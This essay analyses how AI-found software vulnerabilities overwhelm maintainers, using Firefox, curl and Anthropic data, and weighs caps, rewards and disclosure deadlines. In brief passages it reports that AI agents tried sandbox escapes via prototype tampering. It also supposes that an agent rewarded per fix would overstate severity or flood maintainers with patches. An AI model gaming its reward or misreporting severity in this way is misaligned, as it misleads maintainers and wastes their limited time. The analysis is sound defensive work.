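Of the 423 fixes in April, 271 were the ones Mozilla had announced. Outsiders reported 41 others, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla rated 180 of the announced bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over a computer, even when they are rated high. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet exhausted the stock of bugs but was pleased with the trend.

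The October figure comes from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, which warns against comparing it with the number of vulnerabilities listed for earlier releases. Mozilla used to list many of the vulnerabilities it found itself under a single entry. It now publishes a separate entry for each one, and since September it has also released new versions more often (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026).

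The April figure is a fairer comparison because it counts individual bugs. Firefox 159 came out two weeks after Firefox 158 with 167 fixes, a rate of about 360 a month. That is somewhat below April's 423 but more than ten times the 2025 level. One release may be unusual, and some of its fixes may concern bugs that Mozilla had known about for months. Still, half a year after the first large search, the number of fixes remained far above its 2025 level.

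Outsiders were also finding more bugs. They reported 41 of those fixed in April. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for Firefox 153 credits 60 bugs to individual reporters, nearly all of whom seem to be outsiders, and in Firefox 159 OpenAI and independent researchers accounted for 65 in half the time. If Mozilla had already found nearly all the bugs, outsiders should have had more trouble finding new ones. But more outsiders had capable tools by October, so these figures don't show whether they found more because many bugs remained or because more people were searching.

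### The Mythos scan of curl

The curl project offers better evidence that bugs can become scarce. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the scan, mentioned earlier, in which the curl team accepted one of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Somebody with access to the model ran the scan for the project in May, on 178,000 lines of code. The accepted vulnerability was low-severity. Three of the others described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the team classed the fourth as an ordinary bug. In all, the scan found about twenty bugs, with few false alarms among the findings it hadn't labelled as vulnerabilities.

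The same model found much more in Firefox within a few weeks of this scan. Three other AI tools had already searched curl over the previous eight to ten months, leading to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks the earlier tools found the easy bugs, so new ones were slowly becoming harder to find. He also saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools. Either explanation could account for the short list, so we can't tell from this scan which is right.

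The short list was a poor guide to what was left. By 12 June, Stenberg had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for publication, five more than a week earlier, and expected no slowdown. The October release fixed 22, including curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. If that vulnerability was already in the code in May, the scan missed it, because the only one the curl project confirmed from the scan was low-severity.

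#### Measuring whether the stock is running out

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests tracking the age of newly found vulnerabilities and the rate of bug fixes to tell whether a project is running out of bugs. If the tools can find nearly everything, the old bugs will soon be gone and only recent mistakes will be left, so the average age should fall towards zero and the project should have fewer bugs to fix. In April neither measure had started to fall. Stenberg adds that data from one project are weak evidence.

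If anything, curl was still finding older bugs. In an email of 13 March 2026, Stenberg reported the oldest vulnerability the project had ever found, which had been in the code for 24.97 years. The Firefox bugs that Mozilla described in May included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Finding such bugs reduces the number of old ones left, but it also shows that decades of searching by other methods had missed some.

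Both of Stenberg's measures would be slow to reflect a shrinking backlog. His age curve averages over every vulnerability in curl's history, 188 of them by May. If their average age were 7 years and the next 20 were all brand new, the overall average would fall only to 6.3. An average covering only the vulnerabilities found each year would show a change much sooner. The rate of bug fixes depends on the maintainers' capacity as well as the number of bugs, because a team with a long queue fixes as many as it can until the queue is gone. In the 70 days before curl 8.22.0, the project made 302 bug fixes, or 4.3 a day, compared with 1.3 a day over its whole history. This rate shows that the maintainers worked hard, but it doesn't measure how much work remains.

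One reader of Stenberg's post predicted that serious reports would be rare again by the end of 2026, while minor ones would remain more common than before. curl had not reached that point in October, when one release had 22 vulnerabilities. The same reader's point about long-term support versions, which receive fixes but no new features, is more convincing. For such a version, n in the formula above is close to zero. Once the old bugs are gone, most of its remaining bugs will come from earlier fixes, and these die out as long as each fix introduces fewer than one new bug on average. Users who can do without new features may therefore see the flood of reports end first.

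### A search at a constant rate

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the backlog may not shrink. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and told them all to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate while producing 27 million tokens. The rate should have fallen if the bugs had been running out.

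For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code. They found 21 vulnerabilities in 6.5 million tokens, or one per 310,000 tokens, while the group found about one per 100,000. The group did better largely because the independent agents had to stay within the core directories, and about half of the group's 266 findings lay outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding within the core code.

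The constant rate is weaker evidence of a huge supply of bugs than it seems. The group used only 1.8 million tokens per project and found about 18 vulnerabilities in each, so it may have stopped long before the bugs ran out. Its agents also built tools, specialised, and went wherever bugs seemed easiest to find, so they could have kept up the overall rate by leaving places where bugs were getting scarce.

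The overlap between the two searches gives some idea of how much was left. Ecologists count fish by marking a first catch, releasing it, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Here, 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities from the independent agents were also among the group's findings. This suggests that the group had found about 57 percent (12/21) of the core vulnerabilities. Since it had found about 133 there, the estimated total is

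133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233

The two searches together found 142 bugs, so about 90 would remain. This estimate is rough because the searches had so few findings in common that chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 175 to 365. It is also probably too low, because both searches used the same model. Bugs that this model finds easily tend to appear in both searches, which inflates the overlap. Even so, half of the core vulnerabilities within the model's reach may have been gone while the overall rate stayed constant.

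Anthropic doesn't describe any person checking the 266 findings as part of this procedure. If the deciding agent accepted some false findings, they made up part of the constant rate, and agents can keep producing false findings indefinitely.

### When to stop searching

An operator can estimate from the search itself when it is no longer worth continuing. Fuzzing researchers use a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. If n trials have produced f₁ findings that turned up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

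chance that the next trial finds something new ≈ f₁ / n

With 1,000 trials and 20 findings seen exactly once, the chance is about 2 percent.

Suppose 1,000 trials each produce at most one finding, and 20 of them produce a finding that no other trial does. Those 20 are the only trials whose finding would have been new to the other 999. The next trial is in nearly the same position as any of the 1,000 compared with the rest, so its chance of finding something new is also about 20 in 1,000.

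This gives a stopping rule based on cost. If each trial has a 2 percent chance of producing a new finding, the operator should expect to run about 50 trials to get the next one. At $2 per trial, that finding costs $100, plus the cost of the time people spend checking and fixing it. The search should stop when the total exceeds what another finding is worth. An operator who leaves out the maintainers' time will search for too long, as did the agent in the earlier example, which counted only its model fees.

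The estimate gives the chance of a new finding but not the number of bugs left. A 2 percent chance could come from a single bug that one trial in 50 would reveal, or from 2,000 bugs that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being found. The search ends after one more discovery in the first case, but in the second it can continue at almost the same slow rate for tens of thousands of trials.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent and alike, on code that doesn't change. Agents easily break this condition. If an agent reads a list of known bugs and avoids reporting them again, every finding appears exactly once, and f₁ no longer indicates how much is left to find. A shared forum, like the one Anthropic's agents had, can have the same effect. The operator should therefore run some trials without access to earlier findings and record any duplicates.

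Duplicates annoy maintainers, as Torvalds complained, but they are useful evidence of how much is left to find. In the example where four people report the same five bugs, no bug is reported only once, so the estimate is zero. Those four people had probably found nearly everything their tools could find.

#### Why a stronger model resets the estimate

A bug that the current model cannot find never appears in any trial, so it has no effect on f₁. A stronger model may find it easily. The operator then has to restart the count, because the earlier trials reflect what the previous model tends to find. A new prompt or testing tool can have the same effect. An estimate of 2 percent, or even zero, can therefore rise suddenly without any change to the code.

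At Firefox, a second model found more problems after most of the first model's findings had been fixed. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 published vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs, which Mozilla fixed or mostly fixed by Firefox 148. Two versions later, Mythos Preview's findings totaled 271. Mozilla had also improved the software around the model and credits both changes, so the model alone doesn't explain the increase. Anthropic's group experiment is a cleaner comparison because it used the same setup for both models. Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview found 266, though Anthropic's summary of the totals leaves unclear whether the two groups used equal numbers of tokens.

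However, a reset need not bring back as many findings as before. A new model won't find the bugs that maintainers have already fixed, only those that the old model missed. For example, when a new model scanned curl, others had already searched the project well.

Mozilla compares the arrival of AI tools to the early days of fuzzing, which also made many old bugs discoverable at once. If the comparison is right, the Linux kernel offers a longer precedent. Google's syzbot has fuzzed the kernel continuously since 2017, automatically reporting bugs to developers and listing them publicly. By the mid-2020s, developers had fixed thousands of these bugs, but hundreds were still open. Developers kept adding code to the kernel, and syzbot's maintainers kept extending it to parts of the kernel it couldn't reach before. Not every open entry is a dangerous bug, since some crashes are hard to reproduce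 and unrelated changes may have fixed others. But the record suggests that automated searching can keep finding bugs in a large, active project for years.

### Can repair speed up?

Even a steady supply of bugs would be manageable if people could close reports faster. Mozilla increased its monthly fixes more than tenfold in April. Over 100 people contributed code, and others tested the fixes, triaged the reports and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days and warns other teams that they may need to put everything else aside. A paid team can keep this up for a few months, but most projects in Glasswing's queue don't have a hundred people available.

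curl shows what a small team can do when new reports stop. Its open issues and pull requests piled up as the maintainers slowed down during the pause in July. Once they returned to work, they brought the numbers back to normal, according to Stenberg. The ordinary backlog was therefore within their capacity, at least while no vulnerability reports were arriving.

Automated fixes could add capacity without adding people, but the evidence on their quality is mostly informal. Stenberg writes that AI tools can often suggest patches for the bugs they find, but that these usually aren't complete fixes. He has also seen patches that were themselves buggy. The clearest case at curl is the OSS Scanner patch that would have created a vulnerability.

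Patches don't have to be very good to save time. Suppose writing a fix takes 5 hours, as assumed earlier, and reviewing a proposed patch takes 1 hour. If the maintainers can use a share p of the patches and have to start again with the others, the average time per bug is

1 + 5 × (1 − p)

Patches save time as long as more than one in five is usable. If 60 percent are usable, the average time per finding falls from 5 hours to 3.

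New bugs reduce the saving. By the spawn-rate formula, the maintainers make 1 / (1 − r) fixes for every original bug, where r is the number of new bugs per fix. With r at 0.1, writing fixes by hand takes 5.6 hours per original bug. At 3 hours a fix, automated patches would still take less time unless r rose above 0.46, or nearly one new bug for every two fixes. That calculation covers only the maintainers' time, but users also have to live with the new bugs until somebody finds them. A team under pressure may also review a plausible patch less carefully than one it wrote itself.

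A filter such as Microsoft's MDASH reduces the number of reports people have to check, but not the rate of new bugs. To lower that rate, projects have begun to check new code for bugs before accepting it. curl already uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to review pull requests. Stenberg says the tools regularly catch bugs, although some still get through. In May, Mozilla planned to scan each patch as it entered the Firefox code, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. A bug caught at this stage is also easier to fix, since the author still remembers the change and no user has it yet. But the same models help people write more code. If a project accepts twice as much new code and each line is as likely as before to contain a bug that escapes review, the rate of new bugs doubles, and so does the long-run number of reports.

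Developers can also prevent many bugs at once. Firefox's sandbox isolates websites from the rest of the computer. Security researchers had found several ways to escape it by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates that JavaScript objects rely on. Mozilla froze the prototypes so that nobody could alter them, instead of fixing each escape separately. It later found in its logs that the AI agents had tried this route many times and that the change had blocked every attempt.

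A similar change could remove a large share of Firefox's remaining bugs. Of the 167 bugs fixed in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory that it has already released. The programming language Rust prevents most of these, but Mozilla says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++ code. curl's developers have chosen the easier option of removing old features. They plan to drop support for the NTLM login system and the SMB file-sharing protocol, among others, which will also remove any undiscovered bugs in that code.

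## Where should the limit be placed?

Faster repairs and fewer new bugs may eventually shrink the backlog. Until then, someone has to limit what reaches the maintainers. The limit can be placed inside the agent's run, at the point where the agent hands over its work, on the number of unfinished items, or in the goal.

One example can illustrate all four. An agent produces 200 findings a week. The team that receives them can check 40 and fix 10, and half of the findings it checks are real. With no limit, the backlog of unchecked findings grows by 160 a week. The team also confirms 20 real bugs a week but fixes only 10, so the backlog of confirmed bugs grows by 10 a week.

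### Shorter runs and stricter handovers

If findings come at an even rate, halving the run still leaves 100 a week, two and a half times as many as the team can check. The operator would have to cut the run by 80 percent to match what the team can check, and by 90 percent to match what it can repair.

A shorter run also misses real bugs, though how many depends on where the agent looks first. CNCF advises maintainers who scan their own code to have the agent list the source files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, then work down the list. If the list is reasonably accurate, a shorter run mostly skips the files least likely to contain vulnerabilities.

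A proof-of-concept rule applies at the handover. If it removes 70 percent of the 200 findings, 60 remain, which is 20 more than the team can check. Somebody also has to review the proofs. CNCF's contributors have received some that don't compile. Models also tend to write code resembling the project's and attack that instead, which doesn't show that the project itself is vulnerable.

The two limits together leave 30 findings a week, all of which the team can check. But 15 of those are real bugs, so the backlog of unfixed bugs still grows by 5 a week, or 260 a year. If the proofs raise the share of real bugs from half to 80 percent, the backlog grows by 14 a week.

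Both limits are also fixed in advance, so if some maintainers go on holiday and the team can check only 15 findings a week, 30 still arrive.

### Capping unfinished work

A work-in-progress limit caps the number of unfinished items, so new work can enter only when old work leaves. Toyota's factories enforced such limits with cards, and a workstation made more parts only when a card came back from the next station. Engineers call it backpressure when a full queue slows its source in this way.

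Suppose the team accepts at most 80 unchecked findings at a time. The agent reaches that limit in under three days and then has to wait. After that, it can submit a new finding only when the team checks one, so it submits 40 a week. If the team slows to 15 a week, so does the agent. The main advantage of this limit over the others is that nobody has to know the team's capacity beforehand.

The cap also keeps the wait short. With 80 findings in the queue and 40 leaving each week, a new finding waits two weeks. Without a cap, the queue would hold 1,600 after ten weeks, and a finding that arrived then would wait 40 weeks.

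However, a cap on unchecked findings doesn't stop confirmed bugs from piling up. The team still confirms 20 bugs a week and fixes 10, so after a year 520 confirmed bugs are waiting to be fixed. The cap therefore has to include real bugs until they are fixed. Unfixed bugs then fill nearly all of the 80 places within about eight weeks. After that, the agent can hand over only 20 findings a week, of which 10 are real, which is as many as the team can fix.

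| Limit | Findings reaching the team each week | Growth of unchecked pile | Growth of unfixed pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 160 | 10 |
| Run halved | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Proof of concept required | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Both of these | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| At most 80 unchecked | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| At most 80 unchecked or unfixed | 20 | 0 | 0 |

(The last two rows give the weekly figures after the queue has filled up.)

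A cap of 80 is probably too high here. With ten fixes a week and nearly 80 bugs waiting, a confirmed bug takes about eight weeks to repair. A cap of 20 would cut this to about two weeks, and the team would still fix ten bugs a week. A very low cap would sometimes leave the team with nothing to do, because findings don't arrive evenly.

It makes a large difference which items count toward a cap. According to Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026, 1,452 Glasswing reports would have counted toward a cap on reports that maintainers hadn't answered, and about 4,500 toward a cap on reports without a known patch. Items that the maintainers have rejected or decided to leave alone must also stop counting toward the cap.

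### Queues inside agent systems

The documentation for *Gas Town* describes a limit that looks similar. A setting called scheduler.max_polecats caps the number of worker agents running at once, and tasks above the cap wait until a worker is free. The setting is off by default. Its stated purpose is to stay within the model provider's rate limits, so it protects the provider's service and the operator's access to it.

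The cap does little to limit reviewers' workload, because a worker's session ends when it submits a change, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. With a cap of five and half an hour per task, the workers can still submit 240 changes a day. Those changes go into a merge queue, where a program tests them in batches and splits a failing batch to find the faulty change. The documentation does not describe any way for a long merge queue to slow the workers automatically, but an operator can pause the scheduler by hand.

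Backpressure can also move the backlog to the operator's side if the agent keeps searching while it waits for a place in the queue. Something like this happened at Anthropic, where candidates accumulated faster than people could check them. Human review slowed the flow to maintainers, but only by accident, because its speed depended on how many reviewers Anthropic had engaged and not on how busy the maintainers were.

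A backlog is still better on the finder's side than on the maintainers' side. The finder can remove duplicates, improve the patches and choose what to send next, and it usually has more money than the maintainers. If it has no use for a larger backlog, it can stop the search and save money.

### Rewarding merged fixes

The fourth place for a limit is the goal. Suppose the agent earns credit for each fix the maintainers merge, and nothing for a finding. It then does better by writing patches they can accept, which could add to the team's capacity. Ten fixes a week at 5 hours each take 50 hours. If reviewing a patch takes 1 hour and 60 percent of patches are usable, as assumed earlier, a fix takes 3 hours on average, so the same 50 hours are enough for about 17. That is still fewer than 20, but none of the other limits increases the number of repairs.

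The new goal doesn't restrict volume by itself. An agent that loses nothing when maintainers reject a patch may as well send 200 and hope that some get through. The operator can subtract a penalty c for each rejection. If a patch has a probability p of being merged, sending it is worthwhile only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the agent should send only patches that are more likely than not to succeed. With a penalty of 0.25, it should send any patch with more than a 20 percent chance of success.

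This rule favours trivial fixes, because maintainers merge a corrected typo more readily than redesigned memory handling. The operator could give more credit for serious bugs, but then the agent gains by overstating severity, unless the maintainers' rating decides the credit. Maintainers can also encourage trivial reports. CNCF suggests that projects look back at what they fixed and ask whether prioritising minor bugs brought in more reports of them.

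The score also arrives late, because a project may take weeks to merge a fix and by then the run has ended. The operator has to keep the score and use it to direct later runs, so in practice this is as much a goal for the operator as for the agent.

### Pace and deadlines in disclosure policies

Security researchers already have rules about how quickly they release what they find. A deadline such as Anthropic's 90 days limits how long a report can stay private, but it doesn't limit the number of reports.

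Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also commits the company to matching its submissions to what maintainers can absorb. Anthropic says it will not send a large volume to one project without first trying to agree on a rate the maintainers can sustain. This is a work-in-progress limit in spirit, but the policy gives no number, doesn't define "large", and only requires Anthropic to try to reach an agreement. Bugs that attackers are already exploiting are exempt and normally have a seven-day deadline.

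The commitment may also apply to only a minority of what Anthropic sends. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the revised policy doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. By November, 63 percent of Glasswing's reports had gone out without outside review. OSS Scanner relies on the project's consent instead of an agreed pace. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, maintainers who enrol agree to receive unreviewed reports, but not necessarily to a set number of them each week.

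Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, publishes every bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Silvanovich (2026) announced this policy in November in *Policy and Disclosure*. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team sets no pace for individual projects. Silvanovich writes that it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

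Suppose Project Zero sends a vendor three bugs a week. With a 90-day deadline, the vendor can have about 39 open at once, and with a 30-day deadline, about 13. Either way, it has to fix three a week in the long run. All the pressure of a deadline falls on the receiver, but a cap on unfinished items would shift some of it to the finder.

Anthropic is also shortening its deadlines. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for bugs of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainers are making progress. The deadline is counted from the day Anthropic sends the report, so pacing the reports can partly offset the shorter deadlines. A serious bug that is reported after a two-month wait and then has a 30-day deadline stays private for about as long as it would have under the old 90-day rule.

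ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects volunteer maintainers facing such deadlines to burn out and give up. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team sent them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. Her team reports only bugs with a demonstrated impact on security, and she did not say how many it had sent. Maintainers have patched a much smaller share of Glasswing's reports, most of which nobody had checked. These records suggest that volunteers can meet a short deadline when the reports are good and fairly few, which is an argument for pacing.

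### Can it be right to hold back a vulnerability?

The most serious objection to protecting maintainers by limiting reports is that real bugs go unreported. Under the strictest cap in the example, the agent reports 20 findings a week and withholds or never finds the other 180. If half of those 180 are real, 90 bugs a week stay in the software without any maintainer knowing about them. Attackers can look for the same bugs, and the cap doesn't apply to them.

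The risk that attackers will find the same bugs existed before AI agents. Project Zero (2019) wrote that attackers had already found some of the bugs it reported, often enough to affect its policy. Anthropic says rediscovery has become more common as models improve. In November, Google found an exposed server with software called exploit_agent, which somebody had built to research vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks. Finders can also hold bugs back for a long time. VulnCheck calculated from Anthropic's spring figures that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog, and expected other researchers to find many of the same bugs in the meantime.

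Duplicate reports are another sign of rediscovery. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Part of that rise would occur even if no bug had become easier to find, because when four times as many people search the same code, there are about sixteen times as many pairs who could find the same bug. Relying on secrecy is still riskier, because a bug is more likely to come out when more people are looking.

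But withholding a bug report delays the repair only if the maintainers would otherwise have fixed the bug sooner. The team in the example fixes ten bugs a week whether it receives 20 findings or 200. If the agent sends all 200, the unfixed bugs wait with the team instead of with the agent. They remain just as available to attackers, and more people know about them.

There are two exceptions. Maintainers can sometimes protect users without a full repair, for example by switching off the affected feature, but only if they know about the bug. Silvanovich reports that more vendors are trying this. A visible backlog may also help a project get more staff or money. CNCF recommends counting reports and triage times to make that case, and a cap would make the project look less overloaded than it is. A finder could reduce both problems by telling the project how many findings it is holding, which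 parts of the code they affect, and how serious it thinks they are.

An uncapped queue can also delay serious findings. Suppose one of the 200 findings would let an attacker take over a server. If the team works in order of arrival, a report of it that arrives after ten weeks waits another 40 weeks in the uncapped queue. With a cap of 80 unchecked findings, the finder can choose to send it next, and the team reaches it in about two weeks, or sooner if it can move ahead of other reports. Anthropic's exemption for exploited bugs gives them this kind of priority.

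A cap on reports can protect users better than unlimited reporting does, but only if someone picks out the urgent findings. If the finder chose which bugs to report at random, a dangerous bug would wait just as long with the finder as it would have with the maintainers.

Another answer is to give up secrecy. In May, a poster on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) proposed assuming that others can easily find any bug found with a language model, which would make keeping it private pointless. The poster added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers seem to agree. Finders could then list every bug publicly, and maintainers could take the next one when they had time. For bugs that take real effort to find, though, the list would save attackers that effort. curl's maintainers keep more serious reports private for this reason.

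### Ranking by severity

The usual way to pick out urgent findings is to rank them by severity. Silvanovich argues against using severity to set deadlines, because a bug's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it. That is a fair point about deadlines, but it supports ranking by severity. If attackers are equally likely to find two bugs, and one would do a hundred times as much damage, fixing that one first prevents far more harm.

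A finder could also rank bugs by how easy they are to find. If several models report the same bug, or one model finds it in most of its runs, an attacker is more likely to find it too. Duplicate reports therefore show which of the bugs being held back are most at risk.

Ranking only works if the ratings separate the findings. If the agent in the example were as generous as Claude was with the Glasswing findings, and rated 91.5 percent of its 200 high or critical, 183 of them would share first place. The team could check 40 of those, so a truly serious bug would have a 22 percent chance of being checked that week. Choosing at random would give it 20 percent. (The ratings may separate an ordinary batch better, since Glasswing's reports favour serious bugs.)

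For an individual bug, a rating that is too low is worse than one that is too high. If new high-rated findings keep taking up the team's checks, a dangerous bug that the model rated medium could wait indefinitely. The team can guard against this by using perhaps four of its 40 weekly checks on findings drawn at random from the lower ranks. These checks also show how often the ratings are wrong.

Deadlines can also disrupt the ranking. Some vendors told Project Zero that a tight deadline would make them fix its bugs ahead of more severe ones from other sources. A project with reports from several finders may end up fixing bugs in order of deadline rather than severity. Anthropic's policy reduces this problem a little, because Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' severity rating when the two disagree, and a downgraded bug gets 45 days instead of 30.

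Public data can help rank vulnerabilities once they have a public CVE number. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends tools that label known vulnerabilities with data from KEV, the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and from EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each one. This data helps a company decide which updates to install first, but a maintainer with 200 unpublished findings can't look them up in either source.

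### Who should set the limit?

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents by the degree of common governance. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In the third, agents work through public infrastructure with no central authority. The available controls, and who can use them, differ between the settings.

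A company that scans its own code is in the first setting. It runs the agent and employs the people who fix the bugs, so it can cap unfinished work and enforce the cap. A volunteer project that receives reports from strangers is in the third setting. Three parties could set its limit, but each lacks something.

The developer of the agent software can build a limit into every copy but doesn't know how many reports each project can handle. An operator can stop its agent immediately but sees only the reports that agent sends. If a project can handle 20 reports a week and five operators each send 20 because that seems reasonable, the project receives 100. Only the project sees the total and knows its capacity, but it can't control the agents.

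This suggests dividing the job so that the project publishes how many open reports it will accept, operators check for a free place before submitting, and developers make that check the default. The default matters because, as with Gas Town's worker cap, an operator who never looks at the settings has no limit. A platform such as GitHub or HackerOne could count open reports and refuse any above the limit, which would move the project from Reid and colleagues' third setting towards their second. Large finders such as Anthropic and Google are easy to identify and could agree to such a rule. A cap on the project's total would also limit careless or anonymous senders, who could avoid a per-sender cap by opening new accounts.

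With a total cap, a careless sender could fill every place with worthless reports and shut out everyone else. The project would need to reserve some places for people with a good record of finding bugs, and provide a separate route for bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

Letting every receiver choose its own number would also be risky. A software company could set a cap of five to avoid embarrassing reports, and leave its customers exposed. Project Zero introduced deadlines partly to give vendors a reason to fix bugs sooner. A company that sells software can hire more people when reports pile up, so a deadline is a reasonable way to make it hire them. Volunteers mostly can't hire, so an agreed pace makes more sense for them, with a date after which the finder sends a serious bug even if the queue is full.
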